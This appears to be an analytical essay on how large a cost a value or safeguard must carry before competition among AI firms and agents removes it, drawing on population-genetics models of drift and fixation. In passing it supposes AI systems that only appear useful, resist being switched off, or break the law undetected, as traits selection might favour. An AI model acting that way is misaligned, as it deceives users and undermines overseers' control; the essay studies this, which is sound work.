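# How strong a cost must be for competitive selection to eliminate it

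## The claim that competition removes costly values

Natural selection can occur outside biology. Wherever different kinds of things multiply at different rates, and each generation resembles the one before, the faster-growing kinds take up an increasing share of the total. Economists have long applied this idea to firms and investors. Since the early 2000s, some writers on artificial intelligence have used it to forecast that competition will remove any value or safeguard that puts its holder at a disadvantage, because rivals without it will grow faster. An AI company that pays for safety tests has less left to spend on growth than one that skips them. An AI agent (a system that acts on a user's behalf with little supervision) that refuses to lie sometimes loses deals to one that lies. The overhead cost of a value is the competitive performance its holder gives up relative to a rival without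 it.

People who predict that competition will remove costly values seldom say how large the cost has to be, and they often imply that any cost is enough, given enough time. Population geneticists know that this is not true in general, because slightly harmful gene variants sometimes spread through a whole species by chance.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known early version of the argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He described two futures in which evolution keeps producing complex, intelligent organisation while everything people care about disappears, to challenge the assumption that evolution tends towards richer and better forms of life.

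The first scenario begins with uploading, the so far hypothetical transfer of a human mind into software. Uploads can copy themselves, and in time engineers learn to isolate single mental functions and connect functions from different minds. An upload can then outsource its arithmetic, later its use of language, and finally the management of its own life to specialised modules that do these jobs better. Some uploads prefer to keep doing these things themselves, and Bostrom compares them to hobbyists who grow their own vegetables. They enjoy it but are less efficient, so over time they lose to the uploads that outsource. The result may be an enormously productive economy of modules, none of which is a person or has conscious experience. Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, retold this scenario and added an AI version, in which systems with no duty to respect human life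 and property beat systems that aim to protect people.

In Bostrom's second scenario, "all work and no fun", consciousness survives but little else that people value does. People enjoy humour, love, play, art and conversation for their own sake. The dispositions behind these pleasures were adaptive in the human past, but they may not be in future. The fittest worker may be one who does repetitive work without a break to make tiny improvements in some measure of output.

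Both scenarios rest on the premise that less efficient agents lose to more efficient ones over time, but Bostrom does not say how much less efficient. An upload that insists on doing its own arithmetic could be so much less efficient than its competitors that it would clearly lose. An upload that works round the clock except for one hour of conversation a week gives up only about 0.6% of its working time. It is much harder to predict whether competition would remove that hour, and the premise alone is not enough to settle it.

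Bostrom recognized that "outcompeted" can mean two things. A type may die out, or it may survive and even flourish while its share of the total shrinks. Suppose two groups start out equal, and one grows by 1% a year and the other by 2%. After seventy years the slower group has doubled in size, but its share has fallen from a half to a third. Someone who wants good lives to exist and become more numerous has lost nothing so far, but someone who wants good values to decide how the world goes has lost a good deal. Once land, energy or customers run short, the total can't keep growing, and a falling share eventually means falling numbers.

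Bostrom's remedy was a worldwide policy to change what competition rewards. The researcher Carl Shulman has since replied that agents with costly values could compete first and act on those values later. Neither proposal includes an estimate of how large the cost is.

### Hendrycks on AI systems

Bostrom wrote mostly about people and their digital descendants. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the argument to the AI systems that companies and armies are likely to build. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it.

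Hendrycks takes his three conditions for selection from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones (which Hendrycks calls retention), and different variants must spread at different rates (differential fitness).

Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all of these conditions easily. Variation will come from having many systems instead of one all-powerful one, because private users, corporations and armies want different things and a mixed group of specialists often outperforms a uniform one. Traits can be retained without literal reproduction, because developers copy or adjust existing models, and even when they train from scratch they reuse architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. Fitness will differ because users adopt accurate and efficient systems more readily than poor ones. He adds that some less welcome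 traits are also advantages, since a system that only *appears* useful also finds users, and one that is awkward to switch off stays in service longer.

Why should a scruple be a disadvantage? His example is a pair of constraints that a company might give its AI agent, "never break the law" and "don't get caught breaking the law". The agent under the weaker constraint has more options. It may seldom use them, but on the occasions when an undetected breach would pay, it does better. This is persuasive about which agent has the edge, and it also shows how much the size of the edge can vary. If one job in a hundred offers such an opening, and taking it adds a tenth to the value of that job, the strict agent gives up 0.1% on average. If one job in ten does, and taking it doubles the value, the strict agent gives up about 9%. (Both figures ignore fines, and customers who prefer the law-abiding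 agent.)

Some future systems may be able to edit their own values, and Hendrycks expects those that care about anything besides spreading to lose to those that care only about spreading. He calls the end point fitness convergence, and says that all other values would be "sacrificed for fitness and competed away". This is the strong form of the claim, since it sets no minimum cost that a value must have to be eliminated.

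Hendrycks describes how strong selection must be only in qualitative terms, without a scale or threshold. He argues that the conditions for selection will hold, so the open question is how intense the pressure will be. He expects it to be intense if AI systems adapt rapidly, if there are many varied systems, or if economic or international competition is fierce. In his slides of the same title, he calls the matter "a question of degree" and judges that competition and variation will probably both be high. In an appendix, he says that anyone who thinks selection will be weak must argue that adaptation will be slow, that there will be few different agents, and that there will be little competition.

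That list omits how much a particular trait reduces fitness. If the reduction is small, selection against the trait can be weak even in a rapidly adapting, varied and fiercely competitive population. Hendrycks cites Fisher's fundamental theorem, a 1930 result that ties the rate of adaptation to the amount of variation, but the variation in the theorem is variation in fitness. AI systems could differ in their goals, style and manners, but selection would not act on these differences if they had no effect on how fast the systems spread. Hendrycks rightly points out that generations matter more than years, and that millions or billions of AI generations might fit into a human lifetime. More generations allow a small disadvantage to have a larger cumulative effect, but they do not increase the disadvantage in each generation.

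### Cowen's request for a model

Within weeks, the economist Tyler Cowen complained in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) that Hendrycks had offered verbal arguments where a formal model was needed. Evolutionary biology and economics have many such models, he wrote, and he asked why they weren't applied before reaching such extreme conclusions. He said any model should include people's tendency to keep and recommend, at least for a while, the AI systems that please them. It should also include people's ability to use principal-agent contracts, in which someone who delegates work pays for results to give the other party a reason to deliver them. AI systems that avoid risk may shirk under such contracts, but if they shirk altogether, people will stop investing in them.

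Both of Cowen's additions, like most of the later debate, concern the *direction* of selection, meaning which traits it favours. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, compare present AI systems to domestic animals because people decide which ones to develop and release, and note that breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) likewise argues that developers select AI for usefulness, which favours submissive systems over domineering ones. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, considers this much the same as his own distinction between domestic and feral.

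If these critics are right, some scruples carry no overhead cost, because customers or developers reward them. Others would still cost something, and for those we need to know how strong selection is. Boudry and Friederich come closest to addressing this when they say that a process can satisfy Lewontin's conditions to a greater or lesser degree. One of their measures, taken from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, is how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than on accident.

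Formal models now exist, and they treat strength as a separate quantity. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) derives several of its main results by assuming that the AI population has already reached the type that grows fastest. An appendix drops this assumption and follows six types, equally common at the start, over 200 AI generations. The mix takes time to change, so the degree of alignment soon after human control ends may differ considerably from what selection eventually sustains. How well the original assumption holds depends on how fast selection acts and how many AI generations pass in one human generation.

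*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) makes the strength of selection adjustable. The study simulates 512 users of AI assistants, who differ in the model they choose and in the general attitude they tell it to take. Each user now and then looks at a random other user and may copy that person's choices. The probability of copying is

1 / (1 + e^(−βΔf)),

where Δf is how much better the other user is doing and β sets how much that matters. With β at zero the probability is one half whatever the difference in success, and only chance is left. With βΔf at 0.01 it is 50.25%, which is barely distinguishable from a coin toss. The simulation also gives each user's choice of model, and separately of attitude, a 0.25% chance of random replacement. Under moderate selection no combination took over for good, and the population kept fluctuating around a favoured mix.

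### Direction and strength

In a hypothetical street market, a hundred soup stalls use two recipes that customers cannot tell apart, but one recipe needs a slightly more expensive stock. Each spring the council lets every stall to a new tenant, who copies the recipe of one of last year's stalls. This yearly turnover is a *round*, meaning one cycle of copying, reinvestment or replacement. In biology, a round is a generation. Stalls using the expensive recipe make slightly less profit, so fewer tenants copy it. If 99 tenants copy the expensive recipe for every 100 who would copy the cheap one from the same number of stalls, the expensive recipe's *selection coefficient*, written *s*, is 0.01, or 1%. Biologists often give a disadvantage a minus sign, but here *s* is a positive number that measures the size of the disadvantage.

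Tenants also copy a recipe for chance reasons, such as having had lunch at that stall or being a cousin of its owner. Change in the two recipes' shares due only to such chance is called *drift*. If each recipe has fifty stalls, the one with the more expensive stock loses an average of a quarter of a stall in the first year because of that expense, while drift typically moves the count by about five stalls, up or down. Someone watching this market for a few years could not tell that the more expensive recipe was at a disadvantage.

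*Fixation* occurs when all hundred stalls use the same recipe. The other recipe is then gone unless somebody reinvents it. Fixation does not prove that the winner was better, since drift alone eventually causes it in a closed market of limited size. A new recipe that is exactly as good as the old one and starts in a single stall has a one in a hundred chance of taking over the market. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) applies this benchmark to competing AI models, saying that selection favours a newcomer's takeover in a population of N agents only if the probability of that takeover is above 1/N.

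The same reasoning applies to two types of agent or firm that are alike in every respect but one. The costly type holds some value, and pays for it with a growth disadvantage of 0.1%, 1% or 10% per round. The lean type does not hold the value and pays nothing. If the costly type has a share *p* of the population, its expected change in one round is

−*s* × *p* × (1 − *p*) / (1 − *s* × *p*).

This is a special case of the Price equation, the general formula for evolutionary change that Hendrycks also uses. If the costly type starts at 50%, its expected share after one round is 47.4% with a 10% cost, 49.75% with a 1% cost, and 49.975% with a 0.1% cost. The verbal arguments establish only that the expected share falls. Elimination also depends on whether the loss is large enough to stand out from random drift, how many rounds the competition lasts, and whether the people or programs doing the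 selecting can detect a difference of one part in a thousand. If their measurements are too noisy, the growth disadvantage may be smaller than the nominal cost, or may never appear.

For AI, it is not obvious what the competing population consists of. It might consist of firms, with a round of selection each time a firm reinvests its profits or a rival replaces it. It might consist of released models, among which users and developers choose. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) uses a lower level, where the variants are modified models or agents and a generation is one cycle of improvement. The running copies of an agent, which an operator can start or stop at will, are a lower level still. Hendrycks moves between these levels. The web browsers and rival companies in his examples compete over years, but the millions of generations he describes in a lifetime could only be generations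 of software.

Overhead for a company is not necessarily overhead for the running copies of its model, and vice versa. Employing a large safety team adds to the company's expenses but doesn't slow the copies down. Having the model check each action before taking it slows every copy, but the developer may hardly notice the expense if customers pay for the extra computation.

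## Chance and the size of the population

In the market of a hundred soup stalls, chance has about twenty times as much effect in the first year as the expensive recipe's 1% cost. Selection may still outweigh chance eventually, because it acts in the same direction every year. Its effect grows roughly in proportion to the number of years, *t*, whereas random gains and losses partly cancel, so their effect grows only with the square root of *t*. In a market of this size, the two effects become equal after about 400 years.

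The competition seldom lasts that long. If the recipes were equally good, chance alone would give one of them all hundred stalls after about 140 years on average. With 1,000 stalls, chance moves the shares less, so it would take about 1,400 years to do this, while selection has as large an effect as chance after about 40. With ten stalls, chance would take about 14 years, and selection would need about 4,000 to have as large an effect. A finite population therefore can't reliably remove a very small cost, because one recipe usually takes every stall by chance before the cost has much effect.

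### Kimura's formula

In *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population* (1962), the geneticist Motoo Kimura derived a formula for the probability that a gene variant's share of a population reaches 100% before it reaches zero. He treated that share as a quantity that moves in small random steps. R. A. Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright had solved special cases decades earlier, and Kimura's formula includes their results.

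Most animals and plants are diploid, meaning that they carry two copies of each gene. Firms and AI systems are more like bacteria, which are haploid and carry one. In a haploid population of *N* individuals, a type with a starting share *p* and a cost *s* takes over with probability

(e^(2*Nsp*) − 1) / (e^(2*Ns*) − 1).

If the costly type starts with half the population, this simplifies to

1 / (1 + e^(*Ns*)).

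*Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* uses the same starting share in its simulations of evolving cell chemistry. This share is convenient because a type with no cost or advantage has an even chance of taking over. The table gives the costly type's chance of taking over from an equal start.

| Cost per round | *N* = 10 | *N* = 100 | *N* = 1,000 |
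|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 49.8% | 47.5% | 27% |
| 1% | 47.5% | 27% | 0.005% |
| 10% | 27% | 0.005% | practically zero |

The same numbers recur along the diagonals because only the product of *N* and *s* matters. A 10% cost among ten competitors is as likely to survive as a 0.1% cost among a thousand. (The figures for 10% are approximate, since the formula assumes small changes in each round.)

Selection starts to dominate when *s* is near 1/*N*, but the change is gradual. When *s* is a tenth of 1/*N*, the costly type's chance of surviving is 47.5%, which is close to even. At 1/*N* it is 27%, at twice that 12%, and at five times 0.7%. For competition to remove a cost with 99% probability, the cost must be about 4.6/*N*, or 4.6% in a market of a hundred.

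Textbooks put the boundary in slightly different places. Kimura's formula is for diploids and has a 4 where the haploid version has a 2, because a diploid population of *N* individuals holds 2*N* copies of each gene. Authors also differ on whether *s* is the effect of one copy or of two. In his draft textbook chapter *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* (2020), the geneticist Michael Lynch counts a mutation as effectively neutral if 4*Ns* is below 1, but says that efficient selection requires *Ns* above 1. These differences of a factor of 2 or 4 matter little for AI, because nobody knows most of the costs to within a factor of ten.

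### When one type starts as a newcomer

A new type usually begins with one individual rather than an equal share of the population. Suppose all hundred stalls use the expensive recipe until one tenant invents the cheaper version. Kimura's formula gives this newcomer a 2.3% chance of taking over the market. In a very large population, the chance is about 2*s*, or 2%, as Haldane found in 1927. Roughly 98 in 100 such newcomers disappear despite being better, mostly early on, when a little bad luck can wipe them out. If the advantage is only 0.1%, about 499 in 500 disappear.

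A value that everybody holds is therefore fairly safe from any single defector, even in a large market. Its survival depends on how often defectors appear. If a thousand firms in turn drop a safeguard that costs 1%, about twenty of them would be lucky enough to take over.

Chance does not favour the costly type either. In the market of a hundred, a lone stall with the expensive recipe has a 0.3% chance of displacing the cheap one, about a seventh of the chance that a lone stall with the cheap recipe would displace the expensive one. If both kinds of newcomer were rare and appeared equally often, every stall would use the expensive recipe about 12% of the time. If tenants dropped the expensive ingredient more often than they added it, the figure would be lower. Lynch argues similarly that the most common form of a trait in organisms need not be the best one, because its frequency also depends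 on which changes mutation tends to produce. When the cost of a value is effectively neutral, whether the value persists depends on chance and on any tendency people have to adopt or abandon it.

### Effective population size

Kimura's simplest case assumes a population of constant size whose members all have the same prospects, apart from the effect of the cost. Real populations usually drift more than such a population would. Biologists therefore replace the head count *N* in the formula with the *effective population size*, *N*ₑ, the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one.

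Unequal reproduction often causes the difference. Suppose that each year a newspaper reviews ten of the hundred stalls, chosen at random, and every new tenant copies one of those ten. The market still has a hundred stalls, but its recipes drift as they would in a market of ten. If the expensive recipe still carries its 1% cost and half the stalls start with it, its chance of taking over rises from 27% to 47.5%.

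*Not Quite Lost in Translation*, a study of how errors in protein production affect evolution, uses a formula for this effect in haploid populations:

*N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + *v*²),

where *v* is the standard deviation of fitness divided by its average, counting only differences that offspring do not inherit. If luck causes differences as large as the average itself, *v* is 1 and the effective size is half the head count. In the newspaper example *v* is 3, so the effective size is a tenth of it.

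Inequality of this kind also makes it harder for a better type to establish itself. *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes* gives figures for a single newcomer with a 10% advantage in a population of 1,000. If the variance in the number of offspring is half the average number, the newcomer has a 33% chance of taking over. The chance falls to 18% if the variance equals the average, and to 4% if it is five times the average. For the middle case, the paper also compares Kimura's approximation with an exact calculation, and the two differ by about half a percentage point.

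Bottlenecks, which are temporary collapses in numbers, also reduce the effective size, because everybody afterwards copies the few who happened to survive. The effective size over several rounds is the harmonic mean of the sizes in each round, which gives extra weight to small values. A market with a hundred stalls for nine years and ten stalls in the tenth has an ordinary average of 91 but an effective size of about 53.

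For AI systems, the difference between head count and effective size could be very large. A developer may run a million copies of a model, but if it replaces them all with a successor on the same day, they count as one in competition between models. The effective size then depends on how many developers choose their models independently and on how concentrated the market is. With ten equal rivals that replace one another in this way, even a model with a 10% cost would have a fair chance of avoiding elimination.

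### Evidence from genomes

Biologists have been able to test these ideas because species differ greatly in effective population size. Under the neutral theory of molecular evolution, proposed in 1968, most mutations are either neutral or strongly harmful. This theory did not fully explain the data, and in 1973 the geneticist Tomoko Ohta proposed the *nearly neutral theory*, which gives a larger role to mutations with small effects. In her theory, the fraction of mutations that selection can act on depends on the effective population size. A mutation that reduces fitness by one part in 100,000 is effectively neutral if *N*ₑ is 10,000, but has practically no chance of spreading through a population where *N*ₑ is 100 million.

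Lynch reports that effective population sizes range from about 10,000 in some vertebrates to nearly a billion in some bacteria. He also cites estimates from studies of many-celled species that between 10% and 50% of mutations are harmful but reduce fitness by less than one part in 100,000, so the fate of many mutations could depend on population size. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* lists effective sizes for several much-studied species. For a mutation that reduces fitness by one part in a million, these sizes give an *Ns* of about 400 in the gut bacterium *E. coli*, 1 in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, 0.4 in the small weed *Arabidopsis thaliana* and 0.1 in the house mouse (leaving aside the factor of two for diploids). Selection would reliably remove the mutation in the bacterium but hardly affect it in the mouse.

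Mutation-accumulation experiments show what happens when a population is as small as possible. Researchers start with genetically identical lines and let only one individual, or one brother and sister, breed in each line every generation. Lynch calculates that selection in these lines can't remove a mutation unless it changes fitness by about 25% or more. Growth rates and other measures of fitness slowly decline in these experiments, in many different species. Since the researchers choose the breeders without regard to fitness, the decline is good evidence that small costs build up when selection can't remove them.

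Comparisons between wild species are less clear-cut. Researchers usually estimate the share of effectively neutral mutations by comparing, within a species, the variation from mutations that change a protein, which are often harmful, with the variation from silent mutations, which leave the protein unchanged and are mostly harmless. Selection should remove more of the harmful variants in a large population, so the ratio of protein-changing to silent variation should be lower.

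In *From Drift to Draft* (2020), Chen, Glémin and Lascoux tested this prediction in 30 animal and 29 plant species, then studied 11 species with high-quality data more closely. Species can differ in mutation rate as well as population size, and the two effects are hard to separate. They therefore compared regions within each genome, since drift is stronger in some regions than in others. Ohta's model fitted well for species with small effective populations. For species with large ones, the fit improved once the model allowed for beneficial mutations that carry nearby variants with them.

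*A Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes* (2026), which covers organisms whose cells have a nucleus, found no significant relationship between effective size and the ratio across all its species, with effective size explaining about 2% of the variation. When the analysis accounted for whether a species reproduces sexually, the expected relationship appeared, and the two factors together explained 26%. Population size evidently matters, but it is not enough on its own to predict a species' burden of slightly harmful mutations.

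Other comparisons are also mixed. *The distribution of fitness effects of nonsynonymous mutations varies phylogenetically across animals* (2026) estimates that 41.8% of protein-changing mutations in mice are under very strong selection, with 2*Ns* above 1,000, against 5.12% in humans. That fits the theory, since mice have the larger effective population. But the average of 2*Ns* is only 161 in the vaquita, a rare porpoise, and about 100,000 in arctic wolves, which are not especially numerous, so the cost of a typical mutation seems to differ between species as well as population size.

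Populations of the same species should be easier to compare than different species, since they have more in common. *Intra-species differences in population size shape life history and genome evolution* compares three wild populations of one species and finds a higher proportion of slightly harmful new mutations in the population with the smallest effective size. By contrast, *Between but Not Within-Species Variation in the Distribution of Fitness Effects* (2023) reports differences between species but not within them. It describes mixed earlier evidence for the predicted link between smaller effective populations and more mutations that are slightly harmful, although plants that switch to fertilising themselves do acquire both.

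### The drift barrier

Lynch has used the same reasoning to explain why traits stop short of perfection. As a trait improves, the remaining improvements tend to become smaller. Eventually the next one helps so little that selection can't reliably spread it or keep it from decaying. Lynch calls this limit the *drift barrier*, and it should lie closer to perfection in larger populations.

His main example is the mutation rate. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so it is puzzling that evolution has not reduced the rate further. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* gives the drift-barrier explanation. A gene variant that makes copying slightly less accurate causes a few extra mutations, but in a sexual species the mixing of chromosomes soon separates most of them from the variant. The variant's disadvantage is therefore about equal to the harm from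 a single generation of extra mutations. In a small population, this disadvantage is too small for selection to overcome drift.

The broad pattern across species supports this account. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* (2026) notes that mutation rates per generation are two to three orders of magnitude higher in vertebrates than in single-celled organisms with huge effective populations. It expresses less confidence that the theory explains differences among mammals, or even among vertebrates, whose effective population sizes vary much less.

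The yeast study raises a more serious objection. The mutation rate was well above the estimated drift barrier in every species it examined, and over 3,000 times as high in yeast. If those estimates are right, drift does not explain why yeast has not evolved a lower rate, and the authors argue that selection maintains the current one. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* also found that mutation rates could still fall. After researchers deleted a DNA-repair system from laboratory populations, the populations quickly evolved lower rates by other routes.

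The drift barrier indicates which costs are too small for selection to remove reliably. Larger apparent costs can also persist, perhaps because they bring some benefit that nobody has measured.

### Shocks that hit a whole firm

Genetic drift weakens as the population grows because it is the sum of many separate accidents, which average out. Firms also suffer accidents that affect the whole organisation, such as a lawsuit, a failed product or the loss of a founder. A firm can't average these out by hiring more people or running more copies of its model.

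Suppose that two AI firms start at the same size, and one grows 1% a year more slowly because of a safeguard. Suppose too that luck changes the ratio of their sizes by about 20% in a typical year. (More exactly, the yearly change in the logarithm of the ratio has a standard deviation of 0.20. This is an assumption for illustration, not a measurement.) After *t* years, the safeguard has shifted the logarithm by 0.01 × *t*, while luck has typically shifted it by 0.20 × √*t*. The two are equal after

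(0.20 / 0.01)² = 400 years.

The corresponding time is 4 years for a 10% cost and 40,000 years for a 0.1% cost. With a 1% cost, the firm with the safeguard would still be the larger one in about 40% of such pairs after 25 years, and in about 16% after 400 years.

If both firms lasted for ever, the leaner one would eventually pull ahead for good. But suppose that the competition ends once one firm is ten times the size of the other and buys it or drives it out. The firm with the safeguard then wins with probability

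1 / (1 + e^(2*sL*/σ²)),

where *σ* is the typical yearly luck (here 0.20) and *L* is the natural logarithm of ten, about 2.3. The probability is 47% for a cost of 0.1%, 24% for 1%, and one in 100,000 for 10%. The formula has the same shape as Kimura's, but the number of employees or running copies does not appear in it. What matters is the size of the cost compared with the variance of the shocks.

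More *firms* do make a difference, provided that their luck is independent. With a hundred firms on each side, the random part of the average gap between the groups shrinks to a tenth. The cumulative effect of a 1% cost then matches the random part after 4 years instead of 400. The safeguard's effect would be visible in the averages while each firm's fate still depended mostly on luck.

Some shocks affect every firm that holds a certain value. A new law may make safety testing an advantage, or a scandal may discredit all the companies that advertised it. Kimura analysed the equivalent case in genetics, where the advantage of a gene variant changes at random from one generation to the next for all its carriers. He found that a variant that is better on average can disappear even from a very large population if its average advantage is less than half the variance of these changes. In his example,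 where the average advantage is a tenth of the variance, a variant that starts with a 1% share has only about a 3% chance of taking over.

Fluctuations have this effect because they slow compound growth. A type that gains 20% one year and loses 20% the next ends up 4% below where it started, and in Kimura's model this slowdown mainly affects whichever type is rare. If the yearly fluctuations are 20%, the variance is 0.04, so his result applies to average costs below 2%. A type that has an average cost of 1% and starts out as common as its competitor would take over about 18% of the time, however large the population.

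### Where firms differ from genes

Kimura's formula assumes a fixed number of equal individuals. An industry may have three very large firms and two hundred start-ups, and new firms can enter while old ones merge. One can calculate an effective size for such an industry, but it depends on what counts as a round and on whether a large firm's success leads others to imitate it. The formula also assumes that one type eventually takes over the whole population, whereas markets often have room for several kinds of firm.

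A more important difference is that people can change a firm's values on purpose. A bacterium can't respond to faster-growing neighbours by discarding a costly gene, but a chief executive can drop a safeguard after one bad quarter. If the bad quarter was due to luck, the firm has dropped a safeguard that didn't cause it. This can happen even when the safeguard's true cost is far below 1/*N*, so effective neutrality offers less protection in business than in biology. Firms can also make the opposite mistake and copy the safety policy of a rival that succeeded for some other reason.

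Deliberate choice also makes losses easier to reverse. A gene variant that disappears from a population returns only if the same mutation occurs again, but after the last firm abandons a safeguard, a founder can start a new company that has it, or a government can require it of all firms.

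## How many rounds elimination takes

A costly type disappears gradually, even in a population large enough for chance to matter little. Its decline is easiest to follow through its *odds*, the number of costly individuals divided by the number of lean ones. In the soup market, the expensive recipe's 1% cost multiplies its odds by 0.99 each year on average.

Logarithms turn this repeated multiplication into repeated subtraction. If the costly type has a share *p*₀ at the start and *p*ₜ after *t* rounds, then

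ln(*p*ₜ / (1 − *p*ₜ)) = ln(*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)) + *t* × ln(1 − *s*).

When the cost *s* is small, ln(1 − *s*) is almost equal to −*s*, so the log odds fall by about *s* per round. Biologists also use this rule to estimate the strength of selection from the change in log odds. *Mixed Wolbachia infections resolve rapidly during in vitro evolution* follows two strains of *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives inside insect cells, as they compete in fruit-fly cell cultures. The log odds plotted against time should form a straight line whose slope gives the fitness of one strain relative to the other.

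A fall from 50% to 1% of the population takes the odds from 1 to 1/99. The logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so the fall takes about 4.6/*s* rounds. A cost of 0.1% takes about 4,600 rounds, a cost of 1% about 460, and a cost of 10% about 44. Selection reliably beats chance at a cost of about 4.6/*N*, so reliably eliminating a 1% cost takes about 460 rounds and an effective population of about 460.

A costly value lasts longer when nearly everybody holds it. With a 1% cost, a type that starts at 99% of the population falls to 90% after about 240 rounds and to 50% after about 460. Complete disappearance takes longer. *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* gives an average time for a successful new mutation to take over a diploid population, and the haploid equivalent is about (2/*s*) × ln(*N*) generations. For a newcomer with a 1% advantage because it avoids the cost, this is about 1,400 rounds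 in a population of a thousand and only twice that in a population of a million.

### From rounds to years

*On measuring selection in experimental evolution* defines the selection coefficient as a rate, in units of 1/time, so the calendar time needed to eliminate a 1% cost depends on the length of a round. Bacterial generations last between about a tenth of a day and a day, so 460 of them take between 46 days and 15 months. In a market where firms reinvest once a year, 460 rounds take 460 years.

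For AI models, one possible measure of a round's length is how long a model remains the best available. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen other models led it between February 2024 and June 2026. Their median lead was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days. The table shows how long a costly type would take to fall from 50% to 1% if a round lasted seven weeks or one day.

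| Cost per round | Rounds | One round every seven weeks | One round a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,600 | about 620 years | about 12½ years |
| 1% | 460 | about 61 years | about 15 months |
| 10% | 44 | about 6 years | about 6 weeks |

The time a model spends in the lead is only a rough stand-in for the length of a generation. Epoch counts any rise in the estimated score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error, so some leads would be longer under a stricter rule. More importantly, a new leader does not replace the whole population, because many customers keep using the old model and its developer is usually working on a successor that may have the same safeguards.

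Different developers also lead at different times, so each company's own release cycle is longer than seven weeks. By Epoch's release dates, OpenAI released GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 about nine weeks apart on average, and Anthropic released its Opus models from 4 to 4.8 about eleven weeks apart. If each of these intervals counted as one round, eliminating a 1% cost would take between 80 and 95 years.

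Other cycles are much faster. Developers can update a model between major releases. A company that runs AI agents can try out several variants, with different instructions or tools, and keep whichever completes the most tasks. It can also automate the search with a program that repeatedly generates new agent designs, tests them and builds on the best. If each cycle took an hour and had the same effect as one round here, eliminating a 1% cost would take 19 days and eliminating a 0.1% cost would take about six months. This assumes that the tests can detect differences that small.

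Shorter rounds speed up elimination only if each round still imposes the full cost. Suppose a safeguard slows a firm's growth by 1% a year. If the firm reinvests every month instead of every year, the cost is about 0.08% per round, and elimination takes as long as before. But if a scruple loses an agent 1% of its users each time they choose again, it will disappear much sooner if they choose daily than if they choose yearly. Anyone who argues that the speed of software makes elimination faster therefore has to show that the cost recurs at that speed.

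Some competitions may also end before elimination is complete. Calibrated models of financial markets tend to give long elimination times, and space colonisers could run out of unclaimed territory before enough rounds have passed.

### Growth costs and level costs

All of these times assume a *growth cost*, which slows expansion in every round and therefore compounds. A *level cost* lowers output by a fixed share and does not compound. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* states the log-odds rule for two lines of cells that grow continuously without affecting each other, in a form that makes the difference easy to see:

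ln(*P*/*Q*) = ln(*P*₀/*Q*₀) + (*r*ₚ − *r*_q) × *t*.

Here *P* and *Q* are the sizes of the two populations, *P*₀ and *Q*₀ their starting sizes, and *r*ₚ and *r*_q their growth rates. For firms, a growth cost changes the last term, which gets larger with time, while a level cost changes only the starting ratio.

Suppose that two firms would produce the same amount, but one has a safeguard that always lowers its output by 1%. If both grow by 5% a round, the firm with the safeguard keeps 49.75% of their combined output, even after a hundred rounds. If the safeguard instead made the firm's output fall another 1% behind its competitor's every round, its share would be about 27% after a hundred rounds and 1% after 460.

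A level cost can turn into a growth cost if firms pay for expansion out of what they produce. A firm with 1% less output then has 1% less to reinvest, so it grows by 4.95% a year when its rival grows by 5%. This growth cost is about 0.05% a year, and the firm would take about 9,600 years to fall from half of the combined output to 1%. If the rival doubled in size every year, the firm with 1% less output would grow by 99% a year, and the fall would take about 900 years. Fast growth makes a level cost more dangerous, but even then the growth cost can be much smaller than the level cost.

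Safety testing could be either kind of cost. If a developer spends two weeks testing each new model but works on the next one in the meantime, it stays two weeks behind where it would otherwise be. If it can't start the next model until testing ends, the delays add up, and after ten models it is twenty weeks behind, even though the tests might cost the same amount of money in both cases.

The distinction also affects Bostrom's story about digital workers. If uploads pay for their own copies and multiply in proportion to their earnings, a weekly hour of conversation is a growth cost and could eventually eliminate the uploads that take it. If something else limits the number of copies, such as a legal quota, the hour could remain a slight loss of income indefinitely.

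### When conditions change first

After 1/*s* rounds, a costly type that started with half the population has fallen to about 27%. For a 1% cost this takes 100 rounds, or about 13 years if a round lasts seven weeks. In that time a government may make the safeguard compulsory, customers may begin to ask for it, or engineers may find a cheaper version.

If the cost becomes a benefit, the type's log odds start to rise again. A type with a 1% cost falls from 50% to 38% in 50 rounds. If the cost then becomes a 1% benefit, the type returns to 50% after another 50 rounds. If the benefit is only 0.5%, the type still declines over each 100-round cycle, but it takes about 1,800 rounds of repeated cycles to fall to 1%, about four times as long as under a constant 1% cost.

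The outcome of selection depends on how fast conditions change. McEnany and Good (2026), in *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments*, describe two well-understood cases. If conditions change much faster than selection acts, a type's average growth determines whether it spreads or dies out. If one type takes over before conditions change, only the conditions during the takeover matter. *Evaluating the maintenance of disease-associated variation at the blood group-related gene B4galnt2* finds a similar contrast in a model of a mouse gene. All the variants persist when the environment switches quickly, but when it switches slowly, the favoured one takes over and only new mutations can bring the others back.

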